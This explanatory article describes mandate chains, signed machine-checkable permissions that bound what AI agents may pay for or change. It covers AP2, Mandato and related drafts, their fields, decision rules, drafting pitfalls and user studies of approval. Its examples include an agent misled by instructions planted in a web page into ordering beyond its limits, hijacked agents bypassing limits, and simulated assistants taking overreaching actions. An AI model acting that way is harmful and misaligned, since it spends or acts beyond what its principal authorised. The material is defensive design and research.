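# Mandate chains for AI agents: issuing, redeeming and auditing bounded authority over payments and other high-stakes actions

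## What a mandate chain is and why agents need one

A mandate chain is a sequence of signed permissions that links what a person or organisation allowed an AI agent to do with the specific action the agent eventually takes, such as a payment or an order. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that acts on other software to do things like make bookings, pay, file forms and edit records. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may do, within what limits and for how long. Constraints are limits that a program can test against a proposed action, and the verifier is the party that runs those tests before allowing the action. A shop, a payment provider or a pharmacy's ordering system can be a verifier. The chain lets the verifier check the agent's authority before the action,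 and lets an auditor check it months later without relying on the agent's own account.

### Approval first, action later

Suppose a café owner tells an agent on Monday to reorder coffee beans whenever stock runs low, from either of two roasters, for up to £300 an order, until the end of the month. To let it order, she logs it in to her account at a wholesale site or gives it an API key (a secret string that a program sends in place of a password). On Thursday the agent orders a £2,900 espresso machine from a third supplier. It may have misread a stock sheet, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page it visited. The wholesale site finds the login or key valid and ships the machine.

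*Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026) describes the general form of this problem. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises the internet's protocols. The draft is an individual submission from July 2026. No IETF working group has adopted it, and it does not represent IETF consensus.

Yossif calls the moment of approval T0 and the moment of action T1. The human is present at T0 and, by design, absent at T1. A valid session at T1 shows that the caller received authority at some point, but not whether this order, with this supplier and this amount, falls within the limits the human set at T0, because the session does not carry those limits. Security engineers call the result a confused deputy, a program that ends up using someone else's authority for a purpose that person never approved.

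Yossif argues that asking the human again at T1 is impractical because agents act too often. A person can carefully consider only a handful of actions, while an agent can execute thousands, so a prompt for each one defeats the purpose of delegating. Prompts also wear people down. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warned of "consent exhaustion" at Authenticate 2026, a conference on login technology.

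Existing tools cover parts of the gap. OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that let one app use an account held at another, attaches a "scope" to each access token. A scope names a class of operation, such as placing orders, so it cannot distinguish a £30 order from a £2,900 one. Yossif's argument is weaker against newer parts of OAuth, which the draft does not discuss. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests already carries structured, fine-grained permissions, and Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, counts it among the forerunners of a mandate system for agents. Even with that extension, though, an outsider normally has to trust the server that issued the token, because the token does not carry the principal's own signature on the limits.

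Audit logs record actions after they happen, so they can't prevent them. The system that acted usually writes the log as well, so the log is not independent evidence of what it did. Racioppi finds a related weakness when developers write an agent's limits into the application that also executes its actions. A hijacked agent or a faulty integration can bypass those limits, and nobody outside can confirm that the application applied them.

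Websites are building ways to recognise which agent is calling, but Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that identifying an agent does not settle whether to let it in. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity firm iProov, raised the same worry at Authenticate 2026 about an agent that presents a valid passkey (a cryptographic login credential that replaces a password) when nobody has verified what its user wanted done.

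NIST reported in August 2026 that users were oversharing their credentials with their agents. Under new terms at Citi, account holders who give an outside agent access must bear any losses, even if they result from a hack, according to *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026).

Yossif lists what any remedy would have to do. It must bind the details of the action to the limits the principal signed, so that nobody can alter either unnoticed. A party other than the agent must be able to decide whether the action falls inside those limits, and any verifier given the same mandate and action must reach the same verdict. If the check cannot confirm that the action is within the limits, the verdict must be no. The check must also leave evidence that an outsider can verify without trusting the system that acted. The method should work for any kind of action over any channel, and it should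 be able to send borderline cases back to the human without sending back every case. The draft's argument from the logic of delegation seems sound, but the draft specifies no mechanism and offers no data on how often agents overstep.

### Hashes, signatures and proof of possession

A mandate chain relies mainly on three cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives an unrelated hash, and for the functions in current use nobody knows a practical way to construct two documents with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a document, and anyone who holds the original can check the match by recomputing the hash.

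A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical relation between them. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. In the common scheme, to sign a mandate *m* the software first computes its hash H(*m*) and then combines the hash with the private key:

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

Anyone with the public key can then run

Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*)

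and get a yes only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone changes the café owner's limit from £300 to £3,000, the hash changes and verification fails. The party whose signature gives the mandate force is the issuer. This may be the principal, or a service that others trust to sign once the principal has consented. A valid signature does not show that the signer read or understood the text. Nor does it show whose key it was; for that, somebody has to vouch for the link between the key and a person.

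A signed mandate is a file, so a thief can copy it. If anyone who holds a copy can use it, the mandate is a bearer token. The usual defence is to write the agent's public key into the mandate and require whoever presents it to prove they hold the matching private key by signing something new, such as a random number from the verifier or the transaction details. A stolen copy is then useless without the private key. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses this method. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, the mandate that the user signs must contain the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its private key. The method does not protect against an attacker who has taken over the agent, because the attacker can make the agent sign.

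A system can grant permission by identity or by token. With identity, the verifier looks the caller up in a list of who may do what, as a hotel receptionist checks a guest's name against the register. With a token, the caller presents the permission itself, as a guest uses a key card to open a door. Tokens make delegation easier, because a holder can pass on a more limited copy without asking the keeper of the list to add a name. But they are harder to revoke, because a token stays valid until it expires or every verifier learns that it has been cancelled, while a name can be removed from a list immediately. A mandate tied to an agent's key combines the two methods, since the verifier checks for both the right token and the right holder.

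### One order from start to finish

The café owner can use these tools to record her Monday instruction for use on Thursday. She, or software working for her, writes the two roasters, the £300 ceiling and the end date into a mandate. She reads and signs it on a trusted surface, a screen or device that no language model controls, so that the agent cannot alter what she sees. This is an open mandate, which sets limits on future orders without naming a specific one. Her agent may pass part of the job to a second agent, with one roaster and a £150 ceiling. Under a rule called attenuation, each delegation may narrow the authority but never widen it.

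When stock runs low, the agent prepares a closed mandate, which fixes the amount, recipient and content of one order. It then presents the whole chain to the roaster's system, a step called redemption. The verifier checks the signatures and constraints. If they pass, it uses up the permission and accepts the order. It signs a receipt whether it accepts or refuses. The owner can revoke the open mandate before the month ends. If a dispute arises, an auditor starts from the payment and follows the signatures back to the owner's.

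Under this arrangement, the order for the £2,900 espresso machine fails both the supplier and amount checks. A £290 order for beans the café does not need would pass. Racioppi excludes such cases from the threat model because constraints limit an agent's authority but do not affect its judgement.

### Capability tokens and the law of agency

Technically, the mandate descends from the capability, an old idea in computer security. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it, so a program can do only what its tokens allow. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, brought the idea to web services by letting a holder add restrictions to a token before passing it on. Racioppi traces the mandate through capabilities and macaroons, and also relates it to XACML and the W3C's Verifiable Credentials. XACML, a language for access rules, separates the component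 that decides whether to allow access from the one that enforces the decision. Verifiable Credentials are a standard format for signed statements about someone or something.

Mandate chains have an even older ancestor in law, the civil-law contract of mandate, in which one person undertakes to carry out legal acts on another's behalf. Racioppi models the Mandato artefact on the Italian version, in articles 1703 to 1741 of the Civil Code, particularly the form in which the agent acts in the principal's name. The two match closely in places. Civil law has rules for an agent who appoints a substitute, and Mandato treats the whole chain of signed mandates, rather than the last link, as the source of authority. Civil law also lets a principal approve an act afterwards. In Mandato, the principal can add a signed record to a log that nobody may rewrite, ratifying an action that the system had blocked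 or sent for approval. Racioppi wants lawyers and auditors to be able to read the artefact in terms they already use.

The analogy fits less well when the agent is software, because a contract of mandate has two parties and a language model cannot undertake an obligation. A human agent also owes the principal a duty of care, which covers what the instructions leave out, while a program enforces only what the constraints specify. Racioppi concedes that reading a mandate as a legal act of delegation is "not settled doctrine". The system itself is still being built and has an evaluation plan but no measurements yet. Common-law countries have a similar problem, and a panel at Authenticate 2026 discussed the large body of delegation law that developed around estate agents and other human representatives. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said there that the legal protection against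 fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. She welcomed the protocol work but expected long-term trust to need regulation as well.

### Standards, pilots and live payments in 2026

Mandates for agents are most developed in payments. Google introduced the AP2 protocol in September 2025. According to its documentation, it starts with payments because payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted site, and an agent that starts a payment breaks that assumption. The first version concentrated on the core architecture and on "pull" payments such as cards, in which the merchant's side draws the money. The current design has a checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant and covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which authorises the payment. Each exists in an open and a closed form. AP2 leaves the transfer of money to whatever card or bank system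 the payer uses.

In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, and announced version 0.2 in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. This version adds "Human Not Present" payments, in which the agent buys on instructions the user approved earlier, for example when scarce tickets go on sale. That is Yossif's T1. As its number indicates, version 0.2 is still a pre-release.

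According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026), Mastercard contributed a second framework, Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google and announced in March 2026. The framework links the consumer's identity, the instruction and the agent's action in a tamper-resistant record that the consumer, merchant and card issuer can consult in a dispute. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* reports that each party sees only the part of the record it needs.

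Neither contribution is yet a FIDO standard, and the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes only specifications still in development. The FIDO Alliance (2026) said that its Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, would review and develop both contributions. A second group, on agentic authentication, covers how users delegate to agents more generally, and its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, took comments on a draft framework until 30 September 2026. The draft covers permissions that persist, such as a cumulative budget or a recurring purchase, and proposes a shared service where merchants and card issuers can look up what the consumer authorised. The framework would complement Verifiable Intent.

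Few live purchases have been made under these schemes. The closest to the full idea was a cup of coffee that an agent bought on instructions the consumer had recorded in advance. The Paypers reports that this payment ran on Agent Pay, Mastercard's programme for consumer agents, with Verifiable Intent. Worldline, ING and Mastercard announced another live purchase on 2 June 2026, but in that one a merchant's agent proposed concert tickets and the consumer approved the final purchase, according to The Paypers' *Worldline and ING complete European agentic payment*, so it did not test what happens when the principal is away. Santander and Mastercard sent an agent's payment through the bank's live systems under controlled conditions, and The Paypers' *Santander and Mastercard finalise EU agentic payment* notes that this was not a commercial rollout. In Britain, an agent bought nine small pizzas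 by bank payment in a trial inside the financial regulator's sandbox, but Neely points out that the agent belonged to the pizza chain.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is at the pilot stage. The company launched it in June 2026 for small, rapid payments between programs, some worth fractions of a cent, and named more than 30 early supporters. A business gives its agent a credential, defines what the agent may buy and caps the spending, and the service enforces those limits when the agent pays. In one demonstration, a marketing agency's agent made nine payments to two suppliers for research and images, within a budget the agency had approved. Antom, the merchant-payment arm of Ant International, has completed a separate pilot in Singapore. On 20 October 2026, The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* reported that the service was open to developers for testing but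 not yet on sale commercially. Mastercard's chief product officer expects no significant revenue from it within a year of launch, according to Bitcoinist's *Mastercard Just Built A Payment Network For AI Agents*, citing an interview in *Fortune*.

Forecasts for commerce through agents far exceed current use. The FIDO Alliance cites analysts who think it could reach $5 trillion worldwide by 2030. In Halloween week 2026, third-party agents accounted for four Uber rides and about 500 food orders out of roughly 320 million in total, or fewer than two in a million, according to Uber figures that Neely relays from a statement to investors.

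## Writing the mandate

The café owner's instruction named two roasters, a ceiling of £300 an order and an end date. It did not specify how many orders the agent may place, which products count as coffee beans, or what happens to an order just outside the limits. Whoever drafts the mandate has to settle these points, because the verifier can rely only on the mandate.

### The fields

In Mandato, Racioppi defines a mandate as a list of eight items:

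M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

The *id* is a unique identifier, which the principal needs to revoke the mandate and the verifier needs to count its uses. *P* is the principal, who may be a person, an organisation or a role such as finance director, tied to an identity that others can check. *A* is the agent, which Racioppi identifies by its key pair, a fingerprint of the deployed software, and the model and version. AP2 ties an open mandate only to the agent's public key, so the mandate stays valid when the model changes, as long as the key stays the same. A mandate that names the version would presumably stop matching the agent after an upgrade. The principal would then have to sign a new mandate, which prevents an untried model from acting under the old one.

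Σ (capital sigma) is the scope, the set of things the agent may do. Γ (gamma) holds conditions on the circumstances of a call, such as the time of day, the deployment and session it comes from, and a declared purpose. Mandato copies the purpose into every log record for later data-protection checks, but no program tests whether a purchase serves it. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft for a similar format, also treats the purpose as text for audit logs.

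*V* is the validity period. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample open mandates in its documentation last one hour. *D* determines whether the agent may pass authority on to other agents. σ_P (small sigma) is the principal's signature over all the other fields. Before signing, the software writes those fields out in a fixed format so that the same mandate always produces the same hash.

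The scope Σ consists of grants, and each grant has four parts:

g = (τ, Π, κ, q)

τ (tau) names a tool, meaning a function in other software that the agent can call, such as "place order". Π (capital pi) is a set of constraints on the details of the call, κ (kappa) is the oversight class, and *q* is an optional quota, for example a total amount for the whole period of validity.

Mandato, which runs as a relay between the agent and its tools, lets a drafter name a family of tools. The software resolves the family against the server's list when it binds the mandate, so the mandate doesn't cover tools the server adds later. The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for agents' tool calls, uses wildcards. The pattern "purchase_*" matches every tool whose name starts that way, including later additions, and "**" authorises every tool. Common programming libraries differ on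 whether an asterisk matches a dot, so the same pattern could grant more in one program than in another. The specification therefore forbids those libraries and defines its own matching rules.

### Oversight classes and the decision rule

A grant's oversight class takes one of three values. Under "auto", a call that meets the constraints runs without further approval. Under "confirm", the system holds the call until a human approves it, and the approver sees the relevant clause of the mandate beside the proposed action. Under "forbid", the system refuses the call and logs the attempt.

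A grant is admissible for a call if the signatures in the chain verify, the call falls within V and Γ, the tool matches, every constraint in Π holds, and the quota has room left. Mandato then decides as follows:

- PERMIT if an admissible grant has κ = auto.
- ESCALATE (ask the human) if an admissible grant has κ = confirm.
- DENY otherwise.

The last line makes the system refuse by default, so a missing mandate, an expired chain, a bad signature and an unknown tool all result in DENY. The decision does not use any language model output.

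Under the rule as Racioppi prints it, "forbid" cannot make an exception to a broader permission. Suppose the café owner lets her agent place any order with a roaster up to £300, then adds a grant that forbids equipment. An order for a £250 grinder satisfies the first grant, so the rule permits it. A "forbid" on its own has the same effect as no grant, but it records that the principal considered the action and rejected it.

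In Kroehl's draft, the equivalent classes are "allow", "hold" and "forbid", and a prohibition overrides any permission for the same action type. The verifier ignores the constraints of a "forbid" grant, so if both of the owner's grants apply to the action type "order", the ban on equipment also blocks her bean orders. To ban only equipment, the drafter has to make the product category part of the action type. Under either rule, a narrow permission, such as a list of allowed products, is safer than a broad one with exceptions.

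Mandato's evaluation plan, which has produced no results yet, aims to keep added delay to no more than 5% of the tool's median running time for 95% of "auto" calls. It would also measure how long people take to confirm a call and how often they abandon the task. Until those figures exist, nobody can tell how much work a principal can put under "confirm" before people start approving calls without checking them.

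### Why the constraint language stays small

Mandato allows five kinds of constraint. A constraint can require a value in the call to equal a given value, belong to a list, fall within a numeric range or start with certain characters, or it can require a field to be present or absent. Racioppi leaves out loops, calculations and anything else that would turn a constraint into a program, so that an auditor can explain each constraint in one line and checking it always finishes quickly.

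Kroehl goes further and allows only three types of constraint in a grant: an exact match, a list and a range of whole numbers. He argues that two verifiers will always reach the same verdict only if the constraint language is not a programming language. He also excludes matching on opening characters, so an account address that only begins like the right one fails. Mandato permits such matching only on validated identifiers. It would be dangerous on free text, because a web address that begins with "roaster.example" could continue with ".attacker.net".

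Kroehl's grants are too simple to hold a monthly budget. Checking a payment against a budget requires a record of earlier payments, and two verifiers with different records would reach different results. He puts limits that require counting in a separate part of the mandate.

Verifiers will also eventually receive constraints that their software does not recognise. If an employer adds a new "no alcohol" constraint and a shop's old system skips it, the agent can buy wine at that shop but not at an up-to-date one. An attacker who controls the agent will pick the shop with the oldest software. AP2's *Agent Authorization* therefore requires verifiers to treat an unknown constraint as failed. The verifier returns an "unresolved constraint" error, which can prompt a request for the user's direct approval. New constraints will cause many refusals until shops update their systems, but a refused purchase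 is easier to fix than an unauthorised one.

Kroehl's one exception outside the grants lets an issuer mark a limit as not required, so a verifier that does not recognise the limit may ignore it. His example marks an hourly limit on actions this way. A drafter who wants a limit to bind should leave that mark out.

### AP2's eight payment constraints

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints for open payment mandates. A payment must satisfy every one that the mandate contains.

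| Constraint | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Agent recurrence | Reusing the mandate sooner than the stated frequency allows, or more often than a stated maximum |
| Allowed payees | Payments to any merchant not on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | Use of any card or account not on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation service providers | Payments started through any other firm of this kind, which sends bank payments at the payer's request |
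| Amount range | A single payment above the maximum, below the optional minimum or in another currency |
| Budget | Any payment that would take the running total above the limit |
| Reference | Payment for an order that does not descend from one particular open checkout mandate |
| Execution date | Payment before or after the stated dates |

To enforce the budget, the verifier checks that *S* + *a* ≤ *B*, where *S* is the sum of earlier payments under the mandate, *a* is the new amount and *B* is the limit. It must then record *S* + *a* as the new sum, or the next check will start from the wrong figure.

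None of the eight constraints directly limits which goods the agent can buy, but the reference constraint does so indirectly by tying the payment to an open checkout mandate. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two more constraints, a list of allowed merchants and a list of line items. For each line item, the drafter lists the acceptable product IDs and an exact quantity, and a basket with anything missing or extra fails. The café owner can accept either of two blends, but she cannot write "any dark roast" or "between five and ten bags".

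### Two mandates field by field

The table shows the café owner's mandate beside one for an action other than a payment. In the second, the finance director of a restaurant group lets an agent change the bank details the group holds for a flour mill.

| Field | Coffee order | Change of bank details |
|---|---|---|
| P, principal | The café owner | The finance director |
| A, agent | The ordering agent's key | The accounts agent's key |
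| τ, tool | Place order | Change supplier bank details |
| Π, constraints | Payee is one of two roasters; currency is GBP; amount is at most 30,000 pence; products are on a list | Supplier ID is the mill's; account number equals the one the director checked; the call changes no other field |
| κ, oversight | Auto | Confirm |
| q, quota | Four orders, 90,000 pence in total | One change |
| Γ, conditions | Purpose: coffee stock | Office hours; purpose: supplier records |
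| V, validity | To the end of the month | One day |
| D, delegation | One further agent | None |
| σ_P, signature | The owner's | The director's |

The quota is new to the coffee mandate. Without it, an agent that misread the stock sheet could place a £300 order every hour. If the agent has already placed three £290 orders, the quota blocks a fourth for £40 because it would raise the total from £870 to £910. In AP2, the owner would split these limits between two open mandates. The payment mandate would hold the payees, the amount range, the budget and a recurrence constraint set to "on demand" with a maximum of four. The checkout mandate would hold the merchants and products.

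The change of bank details has no amount to cap. It moves no money itself, and the loss comes later, when the group pays its next invoices into a fraudster's account. The mandate therefore has to control the content of the change. The strictest version fixes the whole account number, which the director first checks with the mill by a route the agent cannot influence, such as a call to a known phone number. This comes close to a closed mandate. If the director does not know the number in advance, the mandate can restrict the change only to the mill and perhaps a country code, and a "GB" prefix admits every British account. Protection then depends mostly on the confirmation step.

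If the mill's record is changed to the wrong account, a payment mandate will not catch the mistake, because AP2 describes a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, with no account number. An agent with authority to pay the mill could still satisfy the payee constraint while paying the wrong account. The director can suspend that authority until a colleague has verified the change.

AP2 lets anyone define new mandate types for actions other than payments. They must give each new constraint a unique name and specify its data fields and how it is evaluated. Accounting software would then have to implement all three.

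Formats designed for purchases can also misclassify a change to a supplier's bank details. The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* sorts tools into "read", "write" and "commit", and reserves its strictest mandate, the transaction mandate, for "commit". Its sample settings recognise "commit" tools by names that begin with words such as "purchase" or "transfer", and place every tool whose name begins with "update" under "write", which the specification describes as non-financial. A tool called "update_supplier_bank" would therefore be classed as "write" unless the drafter moved it to "commit". Moving it would still leave a problem, because the specification ties a transaction mandate to its transaction through a hash of the merchant, the items and the total price, and a change of bank details has no items or price.

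### Empty limits and mixed units

Refusal by default blocks actions the principal didn't grant, but it doesn't protect a principal who grants an action and forgets to limit it. Mandato checks that every constraint in Π holds, which is trivially true when Π is empty, so a grant for "place order" with no constraints lets the agent order anything from anyone. Kroehl's grants behave the same way. In AP2 the whole list of constraints is optional, so the payment mandate can name two roasters and set no limit on the amount.

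Leaving a list out of a mandate can have the opposite effect of including an empty one. If an AP2 mandate omits the allowed-payees constraint, the agent may pay any merchant, but if it includes the constraint with an empty list, the agent can pay nobody. Kroehl requires an end date, while AP2 only recommends one. Under the *Mandate Evidence Specification v1*, a mandate with no end date never expires, and one with no maximum number of uses can be used any number of times. Drafting software could prevent most of these errors by refusing to produce a mandate until the drafter has filled in every limit or explicitly chosen "unlimited".

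Mixed units are harder to spot, and AP2's documentation contains an example. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of minor units, such as cents, but the example below that definition has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00. The same figures appear in *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the compiled text for AP2 version 0.2. A strict program would reject 100.50, while a lenient one might read it as dollars, or as cents and cap the purchase at about one dollar.

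The reverse mistake, reading cents as dollars, is more expensive. AP2's full sample mandate has a maximum of 20,000, which means $200, but a verifier that copied the dollar-style example would allow $20,000. The budget constraint has no specified unit, and its example is 1000.00, while payment amounts are in whole cents. A verifier that compares the two numbers directly would refuse the sample purchase, a $199 pair of shoes, because 19,900 exceeds 1,000. The merchant's checkout record in the same documentation lists the shoes at 199.0.

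Minor units also depend on the currency. An amount of 10,000 minor units means $100 in dollars but ¥10,000 in yen, which has no smaller unit in use. The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* avoids the problem by writing amounts as decimal text, such as "99.99", next to a currency code. Either convention works if everyone uses the same one. A simple safeguard is to test each new mandate, before it is signed, against one payment just under the intended limit and one just over.

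Names can cause similar trouble. AP2 requires an ID for each merchant, but its example of an allowed-payees list gives only a name and a website. It also requires the payee to be "present" in the list but doesn't define what counts as a match. A verifier that compares whole entries will refuse a genuine merchant whose entry lacks the ID, while one that compares only names will accept an impostor with the same name.

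### Wishes that no constraint captures

A constraint can test only what appears in the proposed action. "A gift she will like" can't be tested because no field in an order records whether the recipient will like it. The drafter has to substitute limits that a program can check, such as products from her wish list, three shops she uses and a price between £20 and £50. Each limit excludes some bad gifts and some good ones. A right to return the gift would also help. AP2's sample checkout includes a returns policy, but neither of AP2's checkout constraints tests it.

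An example in AP2's documentation includes a similar wish. A user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000, and wants to be "close to the main stage". Existing constraints cover the number and the price, but they cover the position only if the drafter can list acceptable ticket IDs, which may not exist before the sale opens. As partial remedies, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it understood before the user approves, and lets a merchant who is unsure make the user return to confirm the purchase.

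When choosing seats, the shopping agent will use a language model to estimate which ones are close enough. Verifiers can't rely on such an estimate, because AP2 requires them to run their checks in deterministic code.

We don't know how many real instructions have this problem. Racioppi plans to measure the share of pilot users' needs that Mandato's constraints can express, and to list the rest as candidates for new constraint types. A low share would mean that people either sign overly broad mandates or confirm most actions by hand.

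### Purchases that add up

A well-drafted mandate can still lead to an outcome that nobody approved. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that ten purchases that each follow the rules may together make a company dependent on one supplier, spread sensitive data across several services, create overlapping contracts or set a commercial precedent. Experienced buyers notice such patterns because they know why the spending rules exist, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by reaching a harmful result through small, permitted steps.

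Quotas address the part of this objection that a program can measure. A total budget stops many small payments from adding up to a large sum. Separate quotas for each supplier can also limit dependence. If the café owner caps each roaster at £450 within her £900 total, neither can receive more than half of the permitted spending. But a quota covers only actions taken under its own mandate. If the owner's business partner signs another mandate for the same roaster, neither quota limits the combined sum. Racioppi lists conflicting quotas from principals in different organisations among the problems that Mandato does not yet solve.

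The amount of a payment does not show the other commitments that come with it. A £10 software trial may renew every year, bar the company from using a competitor or give the supplier access to customer records. Thoughtworks therefore considers a single budget insufficient and wants the controls to depend on how reversible, valuable and uncertain an action is. Routine digital services could run under standing mandates with fixed caps. New suppliers, long contracts and sensitive data would trigger extra checks, and irreversible or regulated actions might need human approval at any price.

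Much of this fits Mandato's oversight classes. A drafter can set "auto" for existing suppliers and "confirm" for everything else, whatever the amount. Such rules work only if the call contains the facts they depend on. If the ordering tool has a field for the renewal term, a constraint can require it to be zero. If the term appears only in the supplier's conditions of sale, the verifier cannot check it, and the order passes as a £10 purchase.

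## Obtaining the principal's signature

The issuer should sign a mandate only after the principal has agreed to its text. In AP2, the agent turns the principal's instruction into a draft mandate and sends the draft to a trusted surface, which shows it to her. If she consents, the surface creates the signed mandate and returns it to the agent, which stores it until a verifier requests it.

Letting the agent write the draft is convenient because the agent already has the instruction and the software has a list of the fields the format needs. But the agent then proposes the limits on its own authority, and the trusted surface is the main place where anyone can compare those limits with what the principal wanted.

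### The trusted surface

According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the trusted surface can be a separate wallet, a card issuer's app, a phone's operating system, a browser, or a part of the agent's app that runs deterministic code. If the agent will buy while the user is away, AP2 also requires her to authenticate before she leaves, for example with a fingerprint. A chat window would not qualify, because a language model would write the description of the draft and could leave out the ceiling.

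Even a confirmation screen with no language model behind it can mislead if its text doesn't come from the data being signed. AP2's sample request to a wallet has two entries, both supplied by the agent. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, including the merchant's name, the item and the amount, "USD 150.00". The other contains the mandates that the wallet will sign, with the amount written as 15,000 cents. A wallet that displayed the first entry and signed the second without comparing them could show $150 and authorise $1,500. The wallet can avoid this problem by building the screen from the fields it is about to sign.

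### Two trust models

The verifier receives a signed file but doesn't see the approval screen, so it has to rely on somebody's assurance that a person approved the file. AP2 allows two forms of assurance. Either an outside credential issuer vouches for the user's wallet, or the company that provides the agent vouches for its own screen and signs with its own key.

| Step | User credential | Trusted agent provider |
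|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A credential issuer, for example a bank, places a signed credential in the user's wallet. The credential names the wallet's public key. | The provider creates a signing key, and each verifier decides whether to trust that provider. |
| Draft | The agent sends the draft to the wallet with a request to present the credential. | The agent passes the draft to a screen that the provider controls. |
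| Consent | The wallet shows the draft and the user approves it. | The provider's screen shows the draft and the user approves it. |
| Signature | The wallet signs with the key named in the credential. | The provider signs with its own key, for example on a server that the screen contacts. |
| Check | The verifier checks the credential issuer's signature on the credential, then the wallet's signature on the mandate. | The verifier checks the provider's signature on the mandate. |

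With a user credential, the verifier trusts the issuer to allow only wallets that sign after real consent. One credential can serve many agents, and the verifier needs no relationship with any of their providers. The wallet can also hide most of the credential. In AP2's sample, it reveals only the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier. But users need a credential before they can start, and AP2 leaves how it is issued to other standards.

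The provider model needs no credential, so a new customer can begin at once. But a coffee roaster that accepts orders from twelve agent products has to assess twelve providers. Each provider also vouches for consent to its own agent's actions. If the café owner later denies approving a mandate, the provider's signature proves that the provider signed it, but is not independent evidence that she saw the screen.

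The agent must not be able to read the provider's signing key, or to use it without going through the trusted surface. If it can do either, an attacker who hijacks the agent can issue a mandate with any limits they like. The signature will be genuine, and checking the constraints will not help because the attacker wrote them. A stolen wallet key exposes one user, but if a provider signs for all its customers with one key, theft of that key exposes all of them. AP2 refers implementers to its security page for more on these risks, but that page has no entry for the provider's key.

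The two models can be combined, since an agent provider may also issue user credentials. AP2 also mentions that the verifier could directly trust a key belonging to the user, such as a passkey. That could suit a café owner who buys from two roasters that already know her, but it would be harder to extend to shops she has never used.

### Approving the purchase or approving the limits

When the principal signs depends on whether she is present for the purchase. If she is present, the agent first assembles a basket, and the merchant signs it to confirm its contents and price. The trusted surface then shows her the basket and the payment method, and she signs closed mandates for exactly that purchase. If she will be absent, she signs open mandates before the agent shops. The agent then obtains the merchant's signed basket and signs the closed mandates with its own key.

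When the principal is absent, the process therefore depends on a second key, the agent's. AP2 suggests that the language model should not have access to this key either. The model can request a signature, but deterministic code checks the closed mandate before signing it.

Exact approval lets the principal judge things that no constraint can express. She can see that the seats are behind a pillar, or that the agent is about to order £290 of beans when the storeroom is full. Exact approval also reduces the risk of a badly drafted limit, because she has only one amount and one payee to read. But she has to be available for every order, even when tickets sell out in minutes.

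With approval in advance, the café owner signs once for up to four coffee orders, but she has to foresee what might go wrong, and a mistake in the limits affects all four. To keep her informed, AP2 recommends measures such as listing her active mandates and notifying her even when the agent acts alone. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, notes that in either case fraud teams, dispute processes and regulators must establish what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within it.

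Exact approval is clearly better for the finance director's change of bank details, because the change is rare and a mistake would be costly. It is worse for routine coffee orders, because the loss on each is small and the owner may stop reading the prompts after a dozen identical ones.

### How well people check what they approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approving each action with setting rules in advance. In the preregistered study, 113 participants from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule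 of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, while those who set their own rules blocked only 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Most of the overreach in the second group went ahead because participants approved it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases. Only 15 such actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

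These results do not show that open mandates are worse than exact approval. "Allow" in Yan's study meant permission for a whole category, such as spending money, with no ceiling or list of payees. People had good reason to avoid granting such broad permission, and a mandate is narrower. The task was also a simulation with no real money, and Yan assigned later recruits only to the group that set rules. But the study suggests that many people will put off a decision when the software lets them, and that asking again later does not guarantee a careful answer.

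The content of the prompt matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool were permitted, so an ordinary prompt looked harmless.

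| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
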